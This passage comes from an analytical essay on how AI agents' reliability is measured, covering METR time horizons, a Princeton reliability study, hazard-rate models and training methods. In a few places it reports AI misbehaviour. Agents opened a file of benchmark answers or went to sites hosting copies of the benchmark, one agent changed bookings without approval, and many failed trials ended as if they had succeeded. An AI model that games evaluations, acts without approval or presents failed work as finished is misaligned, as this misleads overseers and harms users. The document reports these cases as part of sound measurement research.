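Errors in the human times also bias the horizons. If a task labelled as two hours of work takes 30 minutes, an agent's success on it counts as success at two-hour work. Errors in both directions mix easier and harder tasks together at every labelled length, which makes the fitted curve flatter than the true one. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding noise to the task lengths, recording how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The result suggests that the leading models' 50% horizons should be about 30% shorter and their 80% horizons about 20% longer, but METR can't rule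 out much larger corrections or none.

Those central estimates would reduce a ratio of 10 to about 6. The noise inflates 50% horizons mainly for the most capable models, whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks, so it can also widen the gap between the two horizons somewhat for reasons unrelated to the agents.

### A typical task or a random one

Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so an 80% horizon could mean the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty, or the length at which it has the same chance of completing a task picked at random.

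The two definitions agree at 50% but not at 80%. Suppose that, among tasks of a given length, a third are of average difficulty, a third are much easier and a third are much harder. If an agent's chances of success on the three kinds are 50%, 88% and 12%, it succeeds half the time overall. At a shorter length, where its chance on the average task is 80%, the same differences in difficulty, measured in log-odds, give it 97% on the easy tasks and 35% on the hard ones. Its overall success rate is then only 71%, because its chance on the easy tasks can be at most 20 points above 80%, while its chance on the hard ones can fall much further below. The tasks must be shorter still for the agent to reach 80% on a random one.

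Moss estimated the size of the difference by fitting a statistical model of the kind used to score exams, in which every task has its own difficulty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated 80% horizon was 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones, compared with METR's original figure of 15 minutes. For the strongest AI model in the first version of the analysis, apparently Opus 4.5, the estimates were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, compared with METR's 42 minutes.

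As Moss says, the random-task definition is the one to use, because a person handing an agent a new job usually doesn't know whether it is harder than it looks. METR's staff agreed but pointed out that METR never calculates an average difficulty. It fits its curve to every attempt at every task of about a given length, including hard ones, so its method is already closer to the random-task definition. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's figures describe typical tasks.

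That left the very low estimates unexplained. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also for random tasks, and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. In the discussion of Moss's post, he suggested that the difference came from tasks whose human times were estimated rather than measured. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty, which exaggerates how much tasks vary and lowers the random-task horizon. Moss replied that 80% horizon results depend heavily on the starting assumptions, because the public data include only one human time per task.

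The dispute matters more for the level of the 80% horizon than for its trend. If growth stays exponential, Moss's average forecast is that the 50% horizon will reach one month of work in September 2028. The 80% horizon follows 5 months later on typical tasks and 25 months later on random ones. At Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months, these lags imply that the 50% horizon is roughly 2 times the 80% horizon on typical tasks and 55 times on random ones, though both estimates use the same data. The lags are the same for much longer tasks because Moss's model gives each agent its own ability but not its own slope, which keeps the ratio the same for every agent. The constant lags are therefore not evidence against the two horizons growing at different rates.

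### Bending the curve for every model

Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians, tested another of METR's assumptions, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI model. They replaced the straight line this implies with a spline, a smooth, flexible curve, and used the same one for all 26 models. They divided the tasks into five groups, predicted the results in each group from the other four, and scored the predictions in twelve ways. The spline did better than the straight line on all twelve scores, including three that directly tested the 80% horizon and three that directly tested the 50% horizon.

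Most of the improvement was for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time humans take is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of these models' new 50% horizons fell outside METR's published 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the different curves nearly coincided. The early end of the trend is therefore less certain than it looks. Claude 3 Opus, with its 4-minute horizon, is in the affected range, so its ratio of 8 is a weak baseline for judging whether the ratio has grown since 2024.

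Nguyen and Fithian compared a shared slope with separate slopes for each model, and the shared slope did better on eleven of the twelve scores, including all three for the 80% horizon. The common ratio would therefore generally have predicted Opus 4.5's results on new tasks better than the model's own unusual ratio. This is a reason not to infer much from any single model's ratio, but the ratio could still have drifted slowly across generations. A fit with one slope for older models and another for newer ones could detect such a drift with much less noise than 26 separate slopes.

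Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time tasks take humans beyond the 30 hours that METR's suite covered. If difficulty levelled off again past that point, the ratio between the two horizons would rise for a while, as it can on the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Errors in the human times

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, posted in late November 2026, also covered errors in the human times that don't come from failed attempts. The doubling times stayed just as stable, but the horizons did not. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

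If every task really takes people twice as long as METR's times indicate, both the 50% and 80% horizons double, but the doubling time and the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon don't change. Only an error that varies with task length can affect them. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which is plausible but can't be tested with the public data. In that case, an ordinary professional would need longer for those tasks than METR's times indicate, and the models that can do them would have longer horizons than METR reports. The correction would be larger for the 50% horizon, which lies among longer tasks, so the ratio would grow too.

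### Human success rates as the threshold

All of these estimates use a fixed success rate, although people also fail more often as tasks get longer. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes using people's success rate as the threshold. An agent's horizon is the longest task on which it is at least as reliable as the professionals METR paid to attempt the same work. On this measure, horizons double every 1.9 months.

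The idea has some appeal for employers, because their alternative to the agent is usually a person who also makes mistakes. But the measure is extremely sensitive to the slope of the agent's curve. Suppose an agent's lead over people, in log-odds, is 1.0 on one-minute tasks and shrinks by 0.2 each time the task length doubles. The lead disappears after five doublings, at 32 minutes. If the next agent's lead starts at the same level but shrinks by only 0.1 per doubling, it lasts for ten doublings, or about 17 hours. Once an agent's curve is as flat as the human one, the two never cross and the horizon is infinite. A very short doubling time is to be expected as agents approach that point, and it depends on the slopes, which are the least certain part of METR's fits.

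A flatter curve held down Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, but it lengthens this kind of horizon because it brings an agent's curve closer to the human one.

The human success rates are also a doubtful standard, because boredom and the pay scheme pushed them below what a motivated employee would achieve. The threshold also drops as tasks get longer. If only 40% of people finish a day-long task, an agent passes even if it fails 60% of the time.

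## The Princeton study of reliability and accuracy in 15 models

The claim that agents' reliability lags behind their average success comes mainly from one study. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University published it in February 2026 and revised it in June for the machine-learning conference ICML. They conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy, their term for average success, brought only small gains in reliability. But their measure of reliability covers much more than repeated success, so an agent can get much better at repeating its successes while its reliability score barely changes.

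### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

The study covers models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each model attempted the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. A GAIA question has one short correct answer, but finding it can take several steps of browsing the web, reading files or running code. People answer more than 90% of GAIA questions correctly.

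The protocol calls for five trials of every task, with the temperature at zero for models that allow it. Rabanser and colleagues caution that using zero temperature may overestimate reliability, because an agent tuned for the highest accuracy may need a higher temperature. They also ran the tasks with reworded requests, with rearranged data and with artificial tool failures. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100.

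### The four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues looked for properties that engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries all demand of their systems, and settled on four.

| Dimension | What the score reflects |
|---|---|
| Consistency | How similar repeated trials are in their results, actions and costs |
| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or users rephrase requests |
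| Predictability | How well an agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Consistency is the average of three scores that compare an agent's different trials. Outcome consistency compares whether the agent succeeds or fails. Trajectory consistency compares the types of action it takes and their order. Resource consistency compares its use of resources such as time, money and tool calls.

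Each robustness score is a ratio with a ceiling of 1. An agent that averages 60% normally and 54% with reworded requests scores 0.9 for robustness to wording. Predictability is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. This is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. The overall score is then

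overall reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Outcome consistency, the only part of the score that directly compares successes and failures across identical trials, makes up one ninth of it.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet transfer to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will face or what conditions it will work in. That is a fair description of agents in open use, but a benchmark specifies all three, and pass^k is close to the engineers' definition.

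### What outcome consistency measures

For T tasks with observed success rates p₁ to p_T, the score is

outcome consistency = ((2p₁ − 1)² + (2p₂ − 1)² + … + (2p_T − 1)²) / T

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task scores 0.36 whether the agent passes it in four trials out of five or in only one.

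The score is closely related to pass^k. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4(p − p²), and the average of p² over tasks is pass^2,

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × (average success − pass^2)

Outcome consistency is therefore a measure of the level gap between average success and pass^2. If both rise by 50 points, the score stays exactly the same. (This holds for the shortcut estimate of pass^2, which squares the observed success rates.)

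The first version of the study contained a mistake in this score. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the researchers used a variance formula meant for estimating a wider population's variance from a small sample. That formula gives a larger variance than the one they divided by, so every task with mixed results scored below zero, and their code raised those scores to zero. A task with four successes in five trials scored 0 instead of 0.36. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. Scores from before the correction, such as the 0.65 that Princeton gave an agent averaging 80.8% on the airline tasks, aren't comparable with the current ones.

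The corrected score still depends on the number of trials. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its results sometimes agree by luck, so it averages 0.2 with five trials and 0.33 with three. The researchers accept this because they want to describe the trials they observed.

### What the study found

Rabanser and colleagues report that overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. They suggest that consistent behavior may be easier in a closed airline system than on the open web. Princeton adds that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although GPT-5.5's overall score of 0.79 is higher than the 0.72 of the standard version of GPT-5.2.

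Calibration, the match between an agent's confidence and its success rate, improved clearly. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA. On Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, for example, calibration on GAIA rises from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination falls from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A company that wants to send doubtful cases to its staff needs good discrimination, because it has to identify which answers are likely to be wrong.

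Safety on the airline tasks improved as well. A language model that checked the conversations found a broken rule in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's trials and 6% of GPT-5.5's. The average severity of the violations fell only slightly, from 0.7 to 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a serious one as 1, though GPT-5.5 had very few violations to average. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common problem for all the models.

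Most agents coped well with tool failures and changed data formats but varied in how well they handled reworded requests. The tool-failure results are less impressive than they seem. The test software triggers a fault on 20% of calls, but according to the paper's pseudocode, it then retries the call itself up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. The agent would therefore see an error on only about 2% of calls.

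Trajectory and resource consistency were uneven. Agents tended to choose the same types of action in every trial but in a different order, and their costs varied a great deal on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and small models often matched or beat large ones on this measure. Rabanser and colleagues think that large models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. A simpler explanation is that small models fail more tasks every time, and the formula counts this as just as consistent as succeeding every time. The researchers give a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions, saying that the models probably failed them reliably.

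### Consistent failure and consistent success

Claude 3 Haiku shows how large this effect can be. Its scores on the airline tasks and those of three newer models are on the Google page and on Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model and release date | Average success | Outcome consistency | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall |
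|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 71.8% | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Haiku failed four-fifths of its attempts, but its outcome consistency is well above Gemini 2.5 Pro's and not far below GPT-5.5's. A reader who looked only at outcome consistency would conclude that little had changed in two years.

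The same figures can show how often each model repeated its successes. They fit three trials per task rather than the five in the paper, because 20.5% is 16 successes in 78 trials and no number of successes in 130 trials gives that percentage. With three trials, a task scores 1 if all the results agree and 1/9 if they don't. The outcome score therefore gives the number of tasks on which the results agreed, and together with the average it narrows down how many of those the model passed.

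| Model | Tasks with three identical results, out of 26 | Passed all three | Failed all three | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19 | 1 to 3 | 16 to 18 | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 12 to 15 | 1 to 4 | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 12 or 13 | 7 or 8 | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 18 or 19 | 2 or 3 | 73% |

Haiku and GPT-5.5 differ in outcome consistency by only two tasks with identical results, but Haiku's identical results were nearly all failures, while GPT-5.5's were nearly all successes. Haiku could be trusted to complete at most three of the tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 at least 18. GPT-5.5's average success was 59 points higher than Haiku's and its pass^2 was 62 points higher, so repeatable success rose about as much as average success on these tasks.

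The results on GAIA are less favorable. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Haiku averages 12.9% with an outcome consistency of 0.84, and GPT-5.5 averages 62.8% with an outcome consistency of 0.60. Assuming five trials per question, these scores convert to a pass^2 (the chance of answering a question correctly twice) of about 8% for Haiku and 50% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's average is 50 points higher than Haiku's, but its pass^2 is about 42 points higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, averaging 79.2% with the same outcome consistency as Haiku, which gives a pass^2 of about 74%.

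The 26 airline tasks are also too few to distinguish models with similar scores. If one task went from mixed to identical results, the outcome score would change by 0.03, which is the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

### What moves the overall score

Outcome consistency is such a small part of the overall score that the trend in that score depends mostly on the other parts. On the airline tasks, the overall score rose from 0.70 for Haiku to 0.89 for GPT-5.5, and more than four-fifths of that rise came from predictability.

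Predictability depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe all their metrics as independent of it. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a predictability score equal to its average success rate. The Gemini models come close to this on the airline tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash averages 59.0% and scores 0.60 for predictability, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 82.1% and scores 0.83. Rabanser and colleagues found severe overconfidence in every agent on these tasks. When agents are nearly always confident, their calibration improves when their accuracy rises, so much of the moderate gain in reliability may be the gain in accuracy counted a second time.

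This matters less on GAIA, where GPT-5.2 answers only a third of the questions correctly but scores 0.78 for predictability. Its confidence must therefore help predict whether its answers are correct.

Robustness had almost no room to improve on the airline tasks, because Haiku already scored 0.98. The score is a ratio, so an agent that usually fails can still score high if it fails about as often under difficult conditions. Trajectory and resource consistency can also change without affecting whether the customer gets the right flight. An agent that looks up the reservation before the customer's details in one trial and after them in the next loses points, even if it completes the booking both times.

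The slopes of accuracy and overall reliability are therefore hard to compare. Haiku started at 20.5% for accuracy and 0.70 for reliability, so accuracy could rise by almost 80 points but reliability by only 30. A fairer comparison is the share of the gap between Haiku's score and a perfect score that GPT-5.5 closed on each measure.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tasks | 74% | 62% |
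| GAIA | 57% | 32% |

Reliability still lags on this scale, and clearly so on GAIA. The Princeton finding therefore holds for the researchers' composite score, but it doesn't show that agents have failed to become more dependable in the ordinary sense. On GAIA, one agent gets only 25.7% of the answers right, and few people who needed those answers would call it more reliable than GPT-5.5, yet its overall score is 0.82, higher than the 0.79 listed on Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5.

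### Two objections and the authors' replies

In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability will improve on its own as models become more capable. They point out that agents are still far from perfect, and argue that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in consistency, and that one may handle a reworded request that the other fails. They also want separate scores so that developers have something specific to improve.

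Their data support the point about equal accuracy. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.60, while the four agents closest to it in average success, two above it and two below, score between 0.73 and 0.84. One of them is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a year older and whose average success is ten points lower. GPT-5.5 is therefore erratic on these questions for an agent of its ability. This is better evidence for the researchers' concern than the trend in the overall score, because differences in average success can't easily explain it. On the airline tasks, though, GPT-5.2 has a higher outcome consistency than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.80 compared with 0.73), with nearly the same average success. Together, the two comparisons don't show a general decline in consistency among newer models.

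Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and that an agent with several ways of solving a problem may cope better when one of them fails. During training, a model may also need to try varied approaches to find better ones. They respond that users can change the weights or drop any measure that conflicts with their goals.

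That is sensible advice for choosing an agent, but it weakens any general statement about the trend. A company that must audit every step has good reason to include trajectory consistency, while an airline that cares only about correct bookings could drop both that and resource consistency, so the two would see different rates of progress in the same 15 models. The equal weights in the overall score are only a default, and the researchers acknowledge that their choices of metrics and weights are subjective. In their newsletter on the first version, Rabanser and colleagues called the findings tentative.

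### How they would change benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that evaluators run every task several times and vary the conditions, for instance by rewording requests, renaming database fields or making tools fail at realistic rates. They also recommend replacing fixed task sets with software that generates new versions of the tasks, and repeating the tests regularly because a company's data and tools change after it chooses an agent.

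The Princeton study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, which the researchers list as a limitation. They plan to add Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which could change the results considerably because scaffolds greatly affect scores on other benchmarks.

GAIA illustrates the problem with fixed tests. When the researchers audited their scaffold for the final version, they found that agents could open a file containing the answers, and that some had gone straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. Generated questions would make such shortcuts harder. They also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Such a fault lowers an agent's accuracy but can raise its outcome consistency, because the agent fails those tasks in every trial.

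## Why agents succeed once and fail the next time

Two trials of a task start from the same request, database and tools, but the agent rarely takes the same steps in both. Most of the differences are harmless, because several sequences of steps can produce the correct result. An agent's results on a task are inconsistent when only some of the sequences it takes do so.

### How identical trials diverge

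A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. At temperature 1, the usual setting in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the software uses these probabilities as they are. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token.

Even at temperature zero, repeated trials can differ because the model's token probabilities vary slightly. Computers round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which they add. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 equals 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) equals 0.6. Companies process many requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. The same prompt may therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are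 almost equally likely, that can change which one the software picks.

Such near-ties are rare, but a long run contains many tokens. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, two answers of 100 tokens would match 99% of the time, but two runs of 20,000 tokens would match only 14% of the time. This may be why lowering the temperature does so little to make agents consistent. Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting it to zero never reduced the variation between runs. For Qwen3-32B in one scaffold, the spread in total scores rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, though with ten runs at each setting this could be chance.

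One changed token can alter everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on what it has already written and every tool result so far. Suppose a customer wants to change a basic economy ticket. Two trials may differ at first only in whether the agent writes "booking" or "flights". In one, the agent then looks up the fare type, sees that the policy forbids the change and refuses. In the other, it searches for flights, agrees on one with the customer and calls the update tool, which doesn't check the fare.

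Customers and tools also add variation. Thinkingbox's simulated customer opens with the same message in every trial, but a model generates its later replies, so their wording varies. This can't explain all the inconsistency, because the customer never had to reply in 39% of 15,000 sampled conversations. Thinkingbox's tools are ordinary programs working on a freshly reset database, so the variation in those conversations must have come almost entirely from the agent. Outside a benchmark, search results change and services time out, which gives an agent more chances to behave differently from one run to the next.

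An agent can still succeed after something goes wrong if it recovers. The Thinkingbox researchers sorted failed trials from 14 models by the most visible problem. On average, in 80% of them the agent failed to recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search, sometimes continuing as if the step had worked. For GPT-6 Astra, the share was 97%. The most visible problem may not be the original cause of the failure.

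### Ord's half-life

If any of many steps can end an attempt, agents should fail more often on longer tasks. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford turned this idea into a formula in 2025. Ord assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that for each minute of work a task would take a person, the agent has the same chance of failing, however far it has already got. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way a radioactive substance decays:

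success(t) = 2^(−t/h50)

Here t is the task length and h50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

In this model, every agent's 80% horizon is 0.322 × h50, so its 50% horizon is about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. The model also explains why the two horizons have doubled at the same pace, since halving the hazard rate doubles both. Ord drew his curves over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's own, although his have one adjustable number per agent and METR's have two.

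The measured ratios of 50% to 80% horizons are higher than Ord predicted. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, and METR's later figures mostly give ratios between 5 and 10. METR estimates that correcting for errors in the human times would lower a ratio of 10 to about 6, still nearly twice Ord's prediction.

Ord noticed that his constant-hazard model also fits people badly. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and on more than a fifth of those lasting 12 hours. He put the model's prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, but his formula gives 2^(−8), or 0.4%, so people depart from the model much further than he recognized.

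### Mixtures and declining hazards

In a footnote, Ord suggests that a measured curve could be flatter than his if some tasks carry a higher risk of failure per minute than others. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The last column shows an agent with a single half-life of three hours for comparison.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Single half-life |
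|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 97% | 63% | 80% | 86% |
| 3 hours | 88% | 13% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 hours | 59% | 0.02% | 30% | 6% |

The agent's hazard is constant on each task, but its horizon ratio is 4.5 instead of 3.1. Hard tasks pull down the average success rate at short lengths. At long lengths, nearly all successes come from easy tasks, so the average falls slowly. METR's tasks seem to vary in difficulty like this, since GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others of similar length.

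Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

success(t) = 2^(−(t/h50)^k)

At k = 1 this is Ord's model. When k is below 1, the hazard declines as the task goes on, and the horizon ratio becomes 3.1^(1/k). Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model. It was typically between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. The horizon ratio is 6.6 at k = 0.6 and 3.5 at k = 0.9.

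This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) puts most agents near k = 0.6 and notes that k has changed little as models improved. Newer models instead have a lower hazard throughout a task. The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons depends only on k, so the two horizons have grown at about the same rate.

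Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an ordinary k despite the large gap between its two horizons. METR's revised data probably explain this. On the larger suite, the ratio between the model's two horizons was only about 7, close to the 6.6 that k = 0.6 implies.

A declining hazard could mean that agents that survive the early part of a task have understood it and are less likely to fail later. Hamilton favors an explanation of this kind and suggests that people are better than AI models at correcting errors. But the mixture in the table above would also give a k below 1, even though the agent's risk of failing never falls as it works. METR's results record whether each attempt succeeded but not when it went wrong, so they can't distinguish the two explanations. The hazard is inferred by comparing different tasks, and Hamilton warns that length and difficulty are nearly inseparable in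 the data. Evaluators could separate the explanations by running a few long tasks many times and recording when each failed run became unrecoverable.

The Weibull curve doesn't clearly fit better than METR's logistic curve, since each was the better fit for seven AI models. The two curves nearly agree between 20% and 80% success but diverge at the high success rates that matter most for unsupervised work. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. The choice between Ord's own two models, constant hazard and Weibull, matters almost as much. For an agent with a two-hour 50% horizon, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 104 seconds, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives six seconds. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing such curves at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

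### Short tasks that models still fail

Thinkingbox's five settings allow a rough test of how much task length explains failure. The average number of actions a task requires differs between settings, and an agent can fail at any action. The prediction below starts from the average success of 14 models on the retail tasks and assumes that every action in every setting carries the same risk of failure.

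| Setting | Actions per task | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 4.4 | (starting point) | 58.8% |
| Car insurance | 4.7 | 57% | 33.2% |
| Consulting support desk | 5.8 | 50% | 36.2% |
| Bank support desk | 6.7 | 45% | 37.4% |
| Hotel booking | 8.8 | 35% | 39.6% |

The number of steps is a poor guide to which of these settings an agent can handle. Insurance tasks have the lowest success rate, though they are barely longer than retail tasks and hotel tasks have almost twice as many actions. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of retail trials and 8% of insurance trials. The researchers suggest that this is because models know standard retail procedures better.

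Google DeepMind's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 24, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions instead of long tasks. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. The models answer in a single turn with no tools, so neither a scaffold nor a simulated user can cause variation in their answers.

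The main score, family pass^4, requires a model to answer all four variants of a question correctly in each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers per family. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% of single answers correct and every answer correct in 92.4% of the families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest model 18.6%. The 92.4% reflects more than the chance of repeating one answer, because a model also loses credit if it understands a question but fails a variant.

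If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have answered all 16 questions correctly in only 70% of the families (0.978^16). Its errors therefore cluster in a small number of families, as an agent's failures cluster in some tasks. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text.

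Both hazard models predict lower error rates than this on such short tasks. If a question takes a person 30 seconds and the agent has a 27-hour horizon, the longest METR has reported, a constant hazard would give one failure in about 4,700 attempts. A declining hazard with k = 0.6 would give one in about 180, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra failed one in 45.

That comparison isn't a fair test of the hazard models, however, because METR's tasks are mostly software work and more than half of these questions include an image. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The scores show that leading models have weak spots on very short tasks, but not how common those weak spots are in ordinary use. The questions aren't trivial for people either, since human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, below GPT-6.2 Astra's average,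 and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly.

### What training rewards

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, and the Thinkingbox researchers used a common version called GRPO. Their model attempted each training task eight times, a grader scored each attempt 1 or 0, and the software reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

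This method rewards average success. Raising a task's success rate from 20% to 30% counts as much as raising it from 85% to 95%, even though the first gain adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point to pass^8 and the second adds 39 points. The model also learns little from tasks it has nearly mastered. When all eight attempts succeed, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from them. At a 95% success rate, this happens 66% of the time. The Thinkingbox researchers replaced such groups with new ones and left out tasks that the model seemed to pass at least 90% of the time.

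Repeatable success still improved a good deal after 50 training steps on tasks outside the benchmark. According to Kundu and Milletarì, Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, and the number of tasks it passed in all 20 trials rose from 38 to 107 of the 507 (7.5% to 21.1%). Before training, the model had changed the hotel booking without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, but afterward it left the booking and the payments alone every time.

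The higher average alone would have produced much of this gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6-sol, whose averages are within two points of the trained Qwen model's, have 102 and 82 perfect records. The trained model has 107, which is more than either but less than half of GPT-6 Astra's 231 at a similar average. Training for average success can make an agent more consistent and still leave it far less consistent than another model with a similar average.

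A developer could reward repeatability directly by giving credit only when every attempt in a group succeeds. But a model with a 50% chance of success on a task would succeed on all eight attempts in only about one of every 256 groups of eight, which is too rare for it to learn much. Smaller groups would help, as would training for average success first and switching to group credit later. Rewarding agreement between attempts would be a mistake, because an agent could get that reward by failing the same way every time.

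Making the calculations exactly repeatable wouldn't solve the problem. An agent at temperature zero would then treat identical requests identically, but slightly different wording from the next customer could still lead it to act differently. If it failed a task, it would also fail every retry.

### What repetition can repair

Some inconsistency is an advantage if an operator can run the agent several times and combine the results. The simplest way is to take a majority vote. If a task's success rate is p and each attempt is simply right or wrong, a majority of three is right with probability

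majority of three = 3p² − 2p³

Voting raises a success rate of 80% to 90%, but lowers one of 40% to 35%. It moves each task away from 50%, so it can improve repeatability much more than average success. Take an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on half its tasks and 40% on the other half. Voting raises its average from 60% to 62%, but its pass^8 from 8% to 21%. (If wrong attempts all produce different results, voting does better than this, because two matching correct results can outvote the rest.)

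Operators can also treat disagreement between repeated attempts as a warning. On a task with an 80% success rate, three attempts all succeed 51% of the time and all fail less than 1% of the time. A company that acts only on unanimous results would rarely act wrongly, but it would have to send nearly half of the cases to its staff. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* found the same trade-off in a system that extracts data records. Voting and self-correction withheld doubtful records but did not make the extraction more accurate.

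Retrying until an attempt passes a check is more powerful, provided the check is good. Suppose the check accepts every correct result and also a share f of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until the check accepts a result, the chance that this result is correct is

success with retries = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If an agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts at a task, a perfect check raises that to 100%, and a check that accepts one in ten wrong results raises it to 87%. About two-thirds of failed Thinkingbox trials ended as if they had succeeded, so a check that looked only at how a trial ended would raise 40% to just 50%. Programmers have better checks, because a software project's own tests can often reject a bad patch.

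Both methods assume that a failed attempt leaves nothing behind. A benchmark resets the database before each trial, but an airline can't take back a seat that it has released and another passenger has bought. On a task with an 80% success rate, at least one of three attempts fails 49% of the time, so three attempts on the live system would do more harm than one. The airline could instead run each attempt on a copy of its database, compare the results and apply only the chosen one. That works for database changes, but not for emails, phone calls or payments to outside companies, which take effect immediately.

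## Success rates on work that people delegate in practice

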